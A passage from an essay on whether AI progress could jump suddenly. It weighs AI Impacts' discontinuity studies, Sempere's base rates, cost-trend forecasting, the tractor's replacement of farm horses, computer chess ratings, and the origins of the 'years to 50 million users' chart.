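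A rough calculation supports him. If a metric makes one large robust jump per thousand years on average, it has about a 1 percent chance of making one in any given decade. If thirty metrics mattered and were independent, the chance of at least one such jump in a decade would be about 26 percent. The true figure could be lower, because AI Impacts picked trends that were likely to jump and because related abilities tend to improve together. It could also be higher, because the average includes thousands of years in which little happened. But the objection works only if people name the important metrics in advance, since anyone choosing them afterwards will nearly always find one that jumped.

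Kokotajlo agreed that GPT-3 was probably not a discontinuity in any strategically important way. OpenAI had spent more on it than on earlier models, but the increase followed an existing trend. The disagreement was about whether higher spending might cause a jump later. Kokotajlo pointed out that several historical jumps followed a sudden rise in spending, and that a government could start a secret AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

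His opponent replied by estimating that a five-year US project of this kind, finished in 2021, would have cost about $1 trillion, or 10,000 times as much as the largest AI projects of the time. But the computing power used to train leading models had been growing so fast that a 10,000-fold increase equaled slightly less than four years of progress. By AI Impacts' standard, the project would not have counted as even a small discontinuity.

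The reply weakens the case for a jump from spending, but it also shows a limit of the method. Measuring jumps in years makes them look enormous where progress was slow, as with the pyramids, and small where it was fast. If METR's time horizon doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year. A new model would have to handle tasks about a billion times as long as its predecessor's to be ten years ahead of that trend.

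So the rarity of hundred-year jumps is weak evidence about whether AI might make one or two years of progress overnight, which could be enough to catch everyone unprepared. A fast takeoff also doesn't require a jump, because progress can be very fast and still follow a predictable curve, as a textbook from CeSIA, the French Centre for AI Safety, points out. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reports no convincing reason so far to think a large discontinuity is more likely in AI than in other technologies, where the rate is very low, but it treats the question as open. Estimating that rate requires a sample of technologies that were not chosen because they had jumped.

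## Broad samples: how common jumps are when cases are not picked for drama

A list of famous jumps, however long, can't show how common jumps are. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 technologies jumped far ahead of their trend. A researcher asks friends for examples, and they name 15 that jumped and 15 well-known ones that didn't. Half the technologies on the list jumped, although the true rate is 2 percent. If 200 of the 1,000 had jumped, the friends might well have named the same 30.

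AI Impacts' search for jumps has this problem, as its researchers acknowledge. It is also hard to decide what the full population would be. AI Impacts excluded metrics that someone could construct to contain a jump, such as one shop's weekly seltzer deliveries to a researcher's street around the time her household discovered the shop's low prices. Anyone could invent thousands of these, so "the share of all metrics that jump" has no definite value, and estimating a base rate requires a list that somebody compiled for a purpose other than finding jumps.

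### Fifty technologies from Wikipedia

Nuño Sempere, who had also measured the *Great Eastern*, took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology. The editors who compiled it were probably not thinking about jumps. Sempere read briefly about each technology, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged whether its progress had ever been discontinuous. He thought 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have one and 18 probably had none. He also sorted them by size:

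| Discontinuity | Number | Technologies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Big | 12 | Aviation, nuclear weapons, petroleum, printing, spaceflight, rockets, aluminium, radar, radio, cars, transistors, PCR (a method of copying DNA) |
| Medium | 9 | Including glass, railways, television and the steam engine |
| Small | 11 | Including robotics, batteries, paper and candle making |
| Probably none | 18 | Including telephones, photography, condoms and roller coasters |

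The list is less selective than a collection of suggestions, but it is an odd set of technologies. It includes perpetual motion machines, which could hardly have jumped because none has ever worked. It also has separate entries for rockets and spaceflight, and for cars, diesel cars and motorcycles, so the 50 verdicts are not independent.

Sempere also used "discontinuity" more loosely than AI Impacts did. He counted radar as a big discontinuity because it progressed so fast, even though it went through several wartime versions, each somewhat better than the last. He counted aviation as big for the same reason, although AI Impacts found no jump in airspeed larger than 19 years of progress. Academic writers don't agree on how to use the term either. Verhoeven et al. analysed 4,407 articles that call innovations radical, breakthrough, discontinuous or disruptive, and found the terms as ambiguous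 as they had been twenty years earlier.

One commenter thought researchers should instead ask whether a technology's effects were sudden for other large groups of people. European ships improved gradually for centuries, but their effects on the Aztecs were sudden. Sempere replied that radar also had sudden effects, because German submarines became much less effective once the Allies had it. Neither he nor AI Impacts systematically measured how sudden a technology was for the people it affected.

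### From 12 in 50 to a forecast for AI

Sempere then turned the count into a forecast. Most of the later steps rest on judgement:

| Step | Figure | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technologies with a big discontinuity | 12 of 50, or 24% | Sempere's verdicts |
| Share of these that are large and robust | About one third | Borrowed from AI Impacts' 32% |
| Technologies with a large robust discontinuity | 4 of 50, rounded to about 10% | Multiplication |
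| Yearly chance, for a technology that has one | About 1% | Dates of 11 big discontinuities |
| Chance that AI has one | About 30% | Judgement |
| Yearly chance for AI, if it has one | About 2% | Judgement |

A commenter from AI Impacts explained that it makes sense to multiply the first two figures because AI Impacts' 32 percent is a rate among cases already picked as promising, and Sempere estimated how many ordinary technologies look promising. But the units don't quite match, because AI Impacts counted trends and Sempere counted technologies, and one technology can have many trends.

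The same commenter offered a check using the eight of Sempere's 50 technologies that AI Impacts had investigated. Sempere had called seven of them big and one a possible medium. AI Impacts had found jumps in three, all large and robust. Three in seven is 43 percent, which would imply large and robust jumps in about five of the 50 technologies instead of four. This agrees well with Sempere's 10 percent, but eight cases are very few. Three in eight is compatible with any true rate from about 9 to 76 percent, which would mean anything from one to nine of the 50.

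To estimate the yearly rate, Sempere first measured the time from the earliest mention of each technology to its first big discontinuity. The average was 1,055 years, which implies a chance of about 0.1 percent a year, close to AI Impacts' figure. He thought this was misleading because people had dreamed of flight and printed from blocks long before the modern era. He therefore left out printing and counted from 1750, or from when the technology began if that was later. The remaining eleven intervals ranged from 13 to 163 years and averaged 88, so a technology that will have a big discontinuity has a little over a 1 percent chance of having it in any given year.

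Choosing 1750 makes the rate about twelve times higher. This is reasonable for forecasting a modern technology, since the sample has no big discontinuities between printing in 1450 and petroleum in 1850. The 1 percent estimate also assumes that the chance is the same every year. Sempere warned that there might be a minimum wait after an invention, or that the rate might differ between the invention's first generation and later ones.

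He then raised the chance for AI from 10 to 30 percent, partly because GPT-3 might have been a discontinuity, though others in the discussion disputed that. He said he was not doing this "in a principled way" and expected the number to change if he thought about it more. Taken at face value, 30 percent and 2 percent a year give AI about a 5 or 6 percent chance of a large robust discontinuity in any given decade, compared with about 1 percent for an ordinary technology using the unadjusted figures.

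Sempere later cited his results in the debate over Christiano's views, objecting that big discontinuities are much more common than the 5 percent people kept mentioning. But the 5 percent was Rohin Shah's hypothetical rate for technologies with an immediate large impact. Sempere's big discontinuities included aviation, which did not have an immediate large impact.

### Robotics and condoms

The commenter from AI Impacts also objected that the categories vary in breadth. Robotics contains many separate technologies, each with its own chance of a jump, while condoms are one narrow product. A rate measured on broad fields therefore overstates the chance for any particular technology.

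Sempere later divided his data into 21 broad categories and 29 narrower ones. Big discontinuities occurred in 24 percent of each group, while medium ones occurred in 29 percent of the broad categories and 10 percent of the narrower ones. He suggested that a broad field has more chances for a jump, but that a jump in one part may barely move the whole. It is also easier to improve candle making by 1 percent than aviation. With only five big cases in the broad group and seven in the narrower one, though, the equal rates could easily be luck.

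AI is a broad field, so the higher rate may be the right one for a jump somewhere in it, but most such jumps would not cause a takeoff. The commenter wrote that a sudden advance in diagnosing cancer seems harmless, while one in predicting geopolitics is more worrying. Anyone who applies the base rate to AI has to say whether they mean any jump in the field or one that could cause a takeoff.

### Cost records of more than sixty technologies

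Economists and complexity scientists have used larger datasets and stricter tests to study how closely technologies follow their own trends. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues collected cost and production data for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, covering 10 to 39 years each. They included every series they could find that met basic standards, rather than picking cases for drama.

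They tested six proposed laws by fitting each one to the data up to a past date and forecasting the rest. One law fitted the past well but forecast so badly that they dropped it. The other five performed similarly, with Wright's law the best and a general form of Moore's law close behind. Wright's law says that cost falls by a fixed percentage with every doubling of the total number of units ever made, while the general Moore's law says that it falls by a fixed percentage each year. Errors were larger for forecasts further into the future. Using solar data up to 2009, they expected household solar electricity to cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, give or take a factor of two, and 2 cents in 2030, give or take a factor of about five.

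The two laws perform alike because total production usually grows exponentially. If cost falls by a steady percentage each year while total production rises by a steady percentage, cost also falls by a steady percentage with each doubling of total production. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) confirms that the two laws perform almost equally well, and finds that when one law's forecast is badly wrong, the other's is usually wrong in the same direction by a similar amount.

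The tie doesn't settle whether progress depends on time or on production or effort, and this matters for takeoff. A sudden surge of investment changes little if progress depends on time, but brings faster progress if it depends on production or effort. The same problem arises in AI. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) starts from the fact that METR's time horizon and the computing power used for AI both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. Forecasting what happens if computing power slows down requires a model of how the two are linked, and the paper's model assumes that software alone can't drive a takeoff.

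Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used a similar collection to work out how wrong such forecasts should be. In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a fixed amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. If a forecaster has *m* past yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the expected squared error, measured in units of the squared yearly shock, is

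(*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (τ + τ²/*m*)

The τ term is there because shocks accumulate, and the τ²/*m* term because the forecaster estimated the trend from a short record. With five past changes, the typical error is about 1.5 times a normal yearly shock after one year and nearly 8 times after ten. With sixteen past changes, the ten-year error falls to about 4 times.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula against 6,391 forecasts, each made from six years of data and reaching up to 20 years ahead. The actual squared errors were about twice as large as the formula predicts, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Once they allowed for that, the model fitted well. Trends did sometimes break, but not often or severely enough to make the forecasts unreliable, and they found little evidence that extreme misses were more common than the model implies.

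This is good evidence for gradualists, at least about products already on sale. Transistor costs fell by about 39 percent a year, and an unexpected drop equal to ten years of progress would have been about 21 times the usual yearly shock, which in practice never happens. Aluminium costs fell by about 2 percent a year and fluctuated much more relative to that trend. An unexpected drop equal to ten years of progress would be only 2.5 times the usual shock for aluminium, and might happen about once in 160 years.

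However, technologies that improved faster also varied more from year to year. The cost of DNA sequencing fell by 57 percent in an average year, but ordinary variation could make the fall almost zero one year and 81 percent the next. Rapid improvement can therefore be predictable over a decade but hard to forecast for a particular year.

The sample has its own selection effect. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. This was reasonable because they wanted to study technologies that improve, but it means their results can't be used to estimate the chance that a new technology will improve at all. Each series also follows one product, and only after it has a price. A price series for TNT would not show the atomic bomb, so these records can't be used to measure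 how often a new kind of technology overtakes an old one in a single step.

### Steps and waits

The marketing researchers Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis described progress quite differently in 2005, reporting that performance improves in irregular steps separated by flat periods. In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (2012), Sood, James and colleagues tested this on 25 technologies in six markets, including lighting, computer monitors and car batteries. For each technology, they recorded the best performance of any product on sale, such as the light a lamp gives per watt, for a total of 804 years of data.

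Their model, Step And Wait, predicts how long a technology will stay flat and how big the next improvement will be. They hid the last five years of each record and compared the model's forecasts with those of smooth curves. The model's median error was 0.20, against 0.45 for an exponential curve like Moore's law. When they added information such as the number of competing technologies, the errors fell to 0.13 and 0.30.

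But a forecast of no change had a median error of 0.24, lower than that of every smooth curve that lacked the extra information. Much of the model's success therefore came from predicting no change, which was often correct over five years.

The steps are also less dramatic than they sound. Sood and colleagues counted any improvement, "however small". Steps in incandescent bulbs came almost 20 years apart on average, and a typical one was an improvement of about 12 percent. Steps in fibre-optic cables came about two years apart, and each multiplied speed by about nine. In both cases, an average step delivers only the progress the technology would have made over that interval at its long-run rate. Such a step would score about zero on AI Impacts' measure.

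The steps are also consistent with the smooth cost records. A manufacturer can make the same bulb more cheaply every year without making it brighter, and yearly averages for a whole industry don't show when one firm pulls ahead. The results are most relevant to Christiano's claim that crowded fields produce fewer surprises. As more technologies competed in a market, steps became smaller, as he would expect, but the time between them grew longer.

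*Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026), the newest study in this line, compares two ways of forecasting which capabilities will break their previous record in a given year, with 2,393 predictions from each for the years 2005 to 2023. One uses only four facts about the history of the record, and the other adds twenty indicators about the products on the market. The extra indicators made the forecasts worse in most years and led to overconfidence when the predicted chance was high.

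### What a base rate adds to direct evidence

AI Impacts first asks how likely a large discontinuity would be if nobody knew anything particular about advanced AI, which gives a base rate, and then considers arguments that AI is different. The choice of sample for the base rate matters much less when the evidence that AI is different is strong. Someone who starts at 10 percent and finds evidence twice as likely if a jump is coming as if one isn't should move to 18 percent, while someone who starts at 24 percent should move to 39. If the evidence is twenty times as likely, they should move to 69 and 86 percent.

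We now have plenty of direct evidence about AI, and it should outweigh a count of 50 technologies on most questions, such as how fast AI improved last year. INET Oxford, the institute behind much of the work on cost records, plans to add a public dataset on AI's performance and spread. The base rate is still useful for judging the chance of a jump that the recent trend gives no sign of. METR's time horizon has risen fairly regularly, but that doesn't rule out a jump, since explosives had improved slowly for eleven centuries before the atomic bomb in 1945.

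Sempere also noted that his probabilities may apply only while humans do the research, as they did for all 50 technologies on his list. This limit has since become more important because AI already does part of the work of improving AI.

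## Farm censuses and chess ratings: does steady progress bring sudden replacement?

Samples of jumps compare a technology with its own past. But a technology can stay exactly on its trend and still quickly replace an older rival once it becomes good enough. Andy Jones makes this argument in *Horses*, a five-minute talk from the summer of 2025, published that December.

Jones begins with steam engines, writing: "Progress in engines was steady. Equivalence to horses was sudden." In Jones's account, steam engines appeared around 1700 and improved by about 20 percent a decade for two hundred years, but had no effect on horses for the first 120. Between 1930 and 1950, 90 percent of the horses in the United States disappeared.

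Jones sees the same pattern in chess. Programs have gained about 50 rating points a year since 1985, yet between 2000 and 2010 human grandmasters went from winning 90 percent of their games against computers to losing 90 percent.

The last example is Jones's own job at the AI company Anthropic, where Jones and other early employees answered about 4,000 questions a month from new colleagues in 2024. In December the company's model, Claude, became good enough to answer some of them, and six months later 80 percent of the questions had stopped coming. Jones hopes that people will get the two decades that horses had, but expects them to have much less time.

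The economist Wassily Leontief used horses as a warning to workers much earlier, first in 1966, when the decline of horses was recent, according to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*. By 1982 American unemployment had passed 10 percent, and Leontief saw a chronic rise from one business cycle to the next. That rise then ended, and most economists came to dismiss the comparison. His forecast about people failed, at least on that timetable, but he and Jones could still be right about horses.

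### How fast the horses went

The 90 percent figure is easy to check because the US government counted farm animals regularly. The head counts below come from *Horses and Mules*, a table of census results published by the US Department of Agriculture (USDA). The horsepower figures come from *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001), a study of how the tractor spread.

| Year | Farm horses and mules | Per 100 people | Horsepower of farm animals | Tractors' share of farm horsepower |
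| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1920 | 25.2 million | 24 | 21.0 million | 11% |
| 1930 | 18.9 million | 15 | 16.5 million | 40% |
| 1940 | 13.9 million | 11 | 13.6 million | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.6 million | 5 | 7.7 million | 88% |
| 1959–60 | 3.0 million | 2 | 3.0 million | 97% |

Between 1930 and 1950 the number of horses and mules fell by 60 percent. Horses alone also fell by 60 percent, from 13.5 million to 5.4 million, according to USDA's *Specified Livestock on Farms by Age and Sex Groups*. The animals' total horsepower fell by 53 percent. Because the human population grew by nearly a quarter, the number of horses and mules per person fell by 67 percent, still far short of 90 percent.

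Near the end of the talk, Jones also says that there were 25 million American horses in 1920 and that 93 percent of them had gone "not very long after". By 1959 the number of farm horses and mules was 88 percent below its 1920 level, and the number per person was 93 percent below. Jones may have been using a per-person measure, but that measure took four decades to fall that far.

The total peaked at 26.7 million in 1918, according to Olmstead and Rhode, and fell about 89 percent over the next 42 years, to below 3 million by 1960. The decline sped up in percentage terms. Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, reports that numbers fell 44 percent in the two decades to 1940, 46 percent in the 1940s, and 57 percent in the eight years after that, or about 3, 6 and 10 percent a year. Even so, the drop from 1940 to 1958 was 77 percent, so the decline in the worst two decades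 was still smaller than Jones's figure.

The dates at the start of Jones's story are also confusing. A hundred and twenty years after 1700 is 1820, and the number of American horses kept growing for another century. Farms had 4.3 million horses and mules in 1840 and 25.2 million in 1920, an increase that roughly matched human population growth.

The number of tractors rose from about 246,000 in 1920 to nearly 4.7 million in 1954, while the number of horses and mules fell to 4.1 million. Southeast AgNet (2026), which gives these figures, calls the transition gradual, and that is a fair description if we consider only the counts.

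### Breeders stopped long before the horses were gone

Counts of horses understate how quickly farmers turned to tractors, because horses live for many years and a farmer who stops buying them still has the ones he owns. Suppose a farm has 100 horses of evenly spread ages, each horse lives for 20 years, and the farmer suddenly stops replacing them. The farm loses five horses a year and still has half of them after ten years.

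For this reason, Olmstead and Rhode looked at the power that farmers were adding each year. From the mid-1920s on, horses made up only 15 to 30 percent of this new power, except in 1932 and 1933, the worst years of the Depression. Yet animals still supplied 60 percent of all farm horsepower in 1930. So farmers had already switched most of their new investment to tractors before the disappearance began, by Jones's dates.

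Breeders reacted at about the same time. In six important breeding states, the number of licensed stallions and jacks (the male donkeys that sire mules) peaked around 1915, and by the mid-1920s it had typically fallen to less than a third of that peak. In 1931 USDA pointed out that breeders were producing only half of the 1.3 million foals needed each year to maintain the number of horses and mules on farms. Their average age rose from about 9 years in 1923 to more than 12.5 in 1935.

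Olmstead and Rhode explain the breeders' decisions with the ratio of a grown horse's price to the cost of raising one. When the ratio is below one, buying a grown horse is cheaper than raising a foal. Economists use a similar ratio, called Tobin's q, to study when firms invest in new equipment. From 1914 to 1960, a lasting 10 percent drop in the horse ratio reduced the share of foals in the herd by roughly 7 to 9 percent. The inflation-adjusted price of a grown horse in 1925 was less than half what it had been in 1915.

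This is the best evidence in the farm records for a sudden change. The decisions that ended the working horse took about ten years, and most of the delay afterwards came from waiting for animals to grow old. But it would have been hard to be sure of this in 1925, because breeders had also cut back when horse prices fell in the mid-1890s, and the horse population had later reached new highs. Breeding also picked up slightly in the 1930s, while the Depression was slowing tractor sales.

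Towards the end, many of the surviving animals did little work. Csorba reports a 1956 survey in which about two thirds of the farms that used horses or mules did so on fewer than ten days a year. Fifteen percent of the animals did no farm work or were kept only for riding. Some farmers kept their old horses. In 1940 about 314,000 horses and mules disappeared from farms, but federally inspected slaughterhouses took only 6 percent of them.

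The area of land that horses worked may therefore be a better measure of replacement than the number of horses. Csorba gives the number of horse-drawn machines in 1941 and 1956 and the average area that each one covered. Multiplying the two gives these totals:

| Job | Area worked with horses, 1941 | Area worked with horses, 1956 | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planting corn and cotton | 124 million acres | 11 million acres | 91% |
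| Mowing | 139 million acres | 6 million acres | 96% |
| Sowing grain with drills | 57 million acres | 1 million acres | 98% |

On this measure, horses lost more than 90 percent of their work in fifteen years, which is faster than Jones claims. The figures are rough because Csorba assumed that tractors pulled every machine on any farm that had one, and because the 1941 figure for planters includes a type that the 1956 figure leaves out. They also begin late in the switch to tractors, which already supplied about two thirds of farm horsepower by 1940.

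Towns and mines may have given up horses even faster than farms did. Olmstead and Rhode cite estimates that the number of horses off farms fell from 3.45 million in 1910 to 2.13 million in 1920, and then to 0.38 million in 1925, which would be a loss of 82 percent in the last five years.

The last of these numbers is probably too low. A farm magazine's editorial, reprinted in *Editorial Warns of Coming Shortage of Horses and Mules, 1936* (2013), puts the number of work animals off the farm at 500,000 in 1935, when it should have been below the 1925 level. The 1920 figure is uncertain too, since a USDA bulletin counts only 1.71 million horses off the farm that year, though it leaves out mules. But if the 2.13 million is right and the true figure for 1925 was 700,000, the number of these animals still fell by two thirds in five years, faster than in any five-year period on the farms.

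### What it took to replace a horse

Jones describes engines as improving at one steady rate, but a better engine was not enough to replace a farm horse. The first petrol tractors, in the 1900s, were huge machines modelled on steam ploughs. They could plough, break up soil and drive other machines with a belt, but they couldn't travel between rows of growing crops to weed them, so a farmer who bought one still needed horses.

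Tractors took over the remaining jobs one at a time as their design changed. The Bull of 1913 was the first small and agile tractor, and Henry Ford's Fordson of 1917 was the first to be mass-produced. The Farmall of 1924 could weed between rows, and its engine could also power the machine it towed. Rubber tyres, which arrived in 1932, let tractors haul loads and move between distant fields. They also raised pulling efficiency by as much as half in some jobs. A new hitch with hydraulic controls made tractors much better at handling the tools behind them.

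Even small parts affected how well tractors worked. Roy Bainer, an early tractor owner who became a leading agricultural engineer, recalled that without better air filters his machines lost power and needed valve repairs within a year.

Farmers adopted the good designs quickly. General-purpose tractors like the Farmall made up 38 percent of sales in 1935 and 85 percent in 1940. Within six years of the first rubber tyres, 95 percent of new American tractors had them. Price also mattered. In January 1922, Ford cut the price of the Fordson from $625 to $395.

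Farms used tractors and horses side by side for a long time. In 1940, sixteen years after the Farmall came out, four out of five farms with a tractor still kept horses or mules. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* quotes a 1915 tractor sales booklet that told farmers they would always have to keep some horses for the light jobs. This was accurate for the tractors of 1915 but eventually proved wrong. Olmstead and Rhode judge that by the early 1940s most farms no longer needed horses.

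Tractors also slowed their own spread by making horses cheaper. Northern farmers who bought tractors sold horses and needed less hay, so horses became cheaper for everyone else to buy and feed. In Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi, only 1.3 percent of farms had a tractor in 1925, but horse prices there had already halved since 1920. Olmstead and Rhode found records of California tractor dealers who shipped horses they had taken as trade-ins to the South.

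Later historians also misread the similar costs of using horses and tractors. Many studies found the costs about equal and concluded that the tractor had little advantage. Olmstead and Rhode reply that the costs were close because horse prices kept falling until using a horse cost about as much as using a tractor.

### Railways needed more horses

Engines had replaced horses once before, but that time the number of horses rose. Coaches did nearly disappear between Liverpool and Manchester. Before the railway there opened in 1830, 29 coaches a day ran on the route. By 1833 only one did, so the "annihilation" a coach owner had predicted in 1831 proved right for that route.

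But railways carried so many more passengers and goods that they created a great deal of new work at both ends of the line. Horses made the short journeys that took people and parcels to and from stations. The number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Canals had raised similar fears a century earlier, because a horse can pull about fifty times as much in a boat as in a cart. But cheaper transport increased trade, and the demand for horses held up.

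In an interview published by the Hoover Institution, the historian Matthew Lowenstein puts the turning point for horses at 1920 or a little before. Earlier machines had replaced horses in some jobs while economic growth created others. From about 1920, machines could do almost everything horses did, so growth no longer created work for horses. Even then, Lowenstein says, full replacement wasn't possible until there were trucks, roads that reached the farms, and harvesting machines.

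This history gives some support to economists who expect new technology to create as many jobs as it destroys. They often appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that someone who is worse at every task can still be useful at the one they are least bad at. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* gives an example of why comparative advantage did not keep horses from being replaced.

Suppose that in one day a horse can plough 1 acre or move a ton of goods 5 miles, while a tractor can plough 5 acres or move the same ton 50 miles. The tractor is 5 times as fast at ploughing and 10 times as fast at hauling, so the horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing. Each acre the horse ploughs frees the tractor for a fifth of a day, enough to move the ton another 10 miles. Even so, the farmer gains from keeping the horse only if that extra haulage earns more than the horse costs to keep.

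Feed became cheaper as horses disappeared, and the price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930. One reader of the essay asked why cheaper feed did not keep horses in work, and its author suggested that the other costs of a horse, such as shelter and the farmer's time, had not fallen in the same way. USDA estimates support this. By 1944 tractors were saving American farmers 1.7 billion hours of work a year compared with 1917–21, including 760 million hours of looking after animals. Horses and mules also took up land. In 1915 they ate the produce of about 93 million acres of cropland, more than a quarter of the total harvested.

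Horse numbers are a poor guide to how human employment would change. The number of horses fell because their owners stopped breeding them, while a person who loses a job still needs an income and can vote, retrain or accept lower pay. The comparison does show that surviving many new machines does not guarantee surviving the next one. Horse numbers were still rising in 1900, after the arrival of canals, steamships, railways and bicycles.

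### Grandmasters and computers

Chess is a cleaner test because players and programs have numerical ratings. Under the Elo system, which Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, describes in detail, the difference between two players' ratings determines how many points each should score. A win counts as one point and a draw as half. If a player is *D* points ahead of the opponent, the expected score per game is

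1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

A 200-point lead gives an expected score of just under 76 percent, and an expected score of 90 percent requires a lead of about 382 points. A grandmaster whose score against a computer drops from 90 percent to 10 percent has therefore gone from 382 points ahead to 382 behind, a swing of about 763 points. At Jones's 50 points a year, that takes about 15 years, not ten. A grandmaster who scored 90 percent in 2000 would still have scored about a third of the points in 2010. Jones also writes of winning 90 percent of games, which requires an even larger lead because some of the points normally come from draws.

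The rate is about right. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the best program's rating at around 800 in 1957, the level of a human beginner, though the source for that figure is weak. In 2006 the program Rybka reached 2902, passing the top human rating, Garry Kasparov's 2851. By July 2020 the best program was at 3558. These figures give a gain of 43 points a year up to 2006 and 47 a year afterwards.

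But Jones's dates are too late. Counting back from Rybka at 50 points a year puts the best program at about 2600 in 2000. A player rated 2500, the minimum needed to become a grandmaster, would have scored about 36 percent against it. The same player would have scored 90 percent against the best program in about 1990 and 10 percent in about 2006. The programs' ratings come from games against each other on standard computers, so they may not be exactly comparable to human ratings.

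Matches between the best humans and the best machines also point to an earlier date:

| Year | Match | Human's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1996 | Kasparov against Deep Blue | 4 out of 6 |
| 1997 | Kasparov against Deep Blue | 2½ out of 6 |
| 2002 | Vladimir Kramnik against Deep Fritz | 4 out of 8 |
| 2003 | Kasparov against Deep Junior | 3 out of 6 |
| 2003 | Kasparov against X3D Fritz | 2 out of 4 |
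| 2005 | Michael Adams against Hydra | ½ out of 6 |
| 2006 | Kramnik against Deep Fritz | 2 out of 6 |

These matches gave no reason in 2000 to expect a grandmaster to win nine games out of ten. Deep Blue had already beaten the world champion, although it ran on specially built hardware and a six-game match is too short to show which side was stronger. The best players then drew with the machines for several years before losing clearly in 2005 and 2006. From 1996 to 2006, the champions' share of the points fell from two thirds to one third, a relative loss of about 240 rating points. That is roughly half of what Jones's rate implies for a decade. With so few games against such different machines, the difference may not mean much, but the matches don't suggest a faster change than the ratings do.

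Chess programs' largest jump above the trend between 1984 and 2018 equalled only four years of progress, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*. It came in 2008, when the testers moved some programs to faster computers just as a much stronger program appeared.

Jones is right that results can change quickly while ratings rise steadily. *step changes from steady progress* explains that this happens because results against a fixed rival follow an S-shaped curve. If a program gains 50 rating points a year, a human who scores 99 percent against it loses only about 0.3 percentage points in the next year. The loss is about 2.6 percentage points a year for a human who scores 90 percent, and about 7 when the two are evenly matched. Someone who looked only at results would see almost no change for decades, even though the ratings showed exactly how fast the program was catching up.

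Computers did not put chess players out of work either, because people still wanted something that a better machine could not supply. Stafford notes in *Superhuman intelligence already exists* that a phone app can now play at grandmaster level, yet people still play and watch each other. Magnus Carlsen set the human record rating of 2882 in 2014, eight years after Rybka had passed that level, and AI Impacts thinks that learning from programs probably helped. Horses recovered for a similar reason. In 1999 the United States had about 5.3 million horses and their relatives, almost all for recreation.

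### How long the crossing takes

When a challenger competes with a single rival at a single task, how long it takes to overtake that rival depends on how fast it improves. Chess programs took about fifteen years to gain the 763 rating points that raise an expected score against the same opponent from 10 percent to 90 percent. A program that gained 500 points a year would do it in about eighteen months.

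Replacing a whole workforce takes longer because machines reach the threshold for each job at different times. Tractors could already plough before 1920, but they could not weed between rows until 1924 or haul loads easily until the 1930s. These separate threshold effects spread the replacement of horses over several decades, and the horses' long lives prolonged it further.

AI has only one of these two sources of delay. It becomes able to do different jobs at different times, but a company that already uses a model can give it a new task on the day the model is good enough, without waiting for a factory to build machines or for old equipment to wear out.

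Jones's own experience at Anthropic fits this. Most of the work of answering new colleagues' questions moved to Claude in six months, though Jones says this was only part of the job, and the company had every reason to use its own model. Claude was soon answering 30,000 questions a month, more than seven times as many as the staff had answered before. Most were questions nobody had been asking the staff, so making answers easier to get increased demand, as canals had done for transport. The example shows how quickly AI can take over a single task, but not how long an occupation will last. The expectation that people will have less time than horses did rests mainly on this one case.

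The corrected stories fit a slow takeoff better than a fast one. Replacement took three years for the Liverpool coaches, at least five for town horses, about fifteen in chess and about forty for farm horses, and in every case a weaker machine was in use beforehand. But the stories are also evidence against assuming that smooth progress in capability will bring equally smooth changes in employment. By the mid-1920s, American farmers had moved most of their new investment to tractors, though they still owned more than 20 million horses and mules. For AI, the closest equivalents to that new investment are the work that companies give to new systems and the number of people they hire, both of which could change well before total employment does.

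## Adoption counts: "years to reach 50 million users" and the claim that diffusion is speeding up

Tractors took about forty years to replace the horses on American farms. Many people believe that technologies now spread much faster, and they often cite a chart in which radio took 38 years to reach 50 million users, television 13 and the internet four. Newer versions add ChatGPT, launched in November 2022, with 100 million users in two months. In *2025 Survey of Product Impact in the Connected Economy*, a report for a technology trade association, Wagener (2025) states that people have adopted each general purpose technology faster than the one before. If that is right, AI should not need decades to spread.

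### Where the 38 years came from

*The Internet as Hyperbole* (Hannemyr, 2003) traced the first three figures. In January 2001, Hannemyr and some helpers found several hundred examples of the claim in advertisements, political speeches and academic papers. Most gave no source. Others credited one of more than a dozen people, including Bill Gates. An investment newsletter gave the same figures of 38, 13 and four years for Asia.

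The earliest example was a graph in a 1997 report on online shopping by the investment bank Morgan Stanley. The graph starts radio in 1922 and shows about 50 million American users in 1960, which gives the 38-year figure. It also shows about 45 million television users in 1960. Hannemyr's estimates for that year are about three times as high, at 149 million for radio and 142 million for television.

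Hannemyr could not explain the difference, and Morgan Stanley's analysts did not reply to questions about their source. The graph most likely counts households rather than people. Hannemyr had multiplied the number of households that owned a set by the average household size, about 3.3 people in 1960. Without that multiplication, the figures are 45 million households with a radio and 43 million with a television, close to the numbers on the graph.

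If so, the 38 years mostly reflect growth in the number of US households. The country had about 24 million households in 1920 and did not have 50 million until the late 1950s, so radio could not have reached the mark much sooner even if every household had bought a set immediately.

In April 1998 the US Department of Commerce described the graph in words. It kept the American figures for radio and television, but for the internet it used estimates of users worldwide. It also counted the internet's years from 1993, when the first test version of the Mosaic web browser came out. By 1994 the internet had more than six million American users, and online services such as CompuServe and America Online were about to connect roughly eight million existing subscribers to it.

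The figures then changed as people repeated them. The Observer, a British newspaper, gave radio 37 years and the World Wide Web just over three, and a group of academics who cited the Observer added that the radio listeners were "world-wide". Hannemyr found that a 2004 article in a leading computing journal had cited Hannemyr's own paper as proof that the internet had spread far faster than earlier media. The article had quoted the popular belief that Hannemyr describes in the paper's opening lines and then rejects.

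### The same comparison with consistent rules

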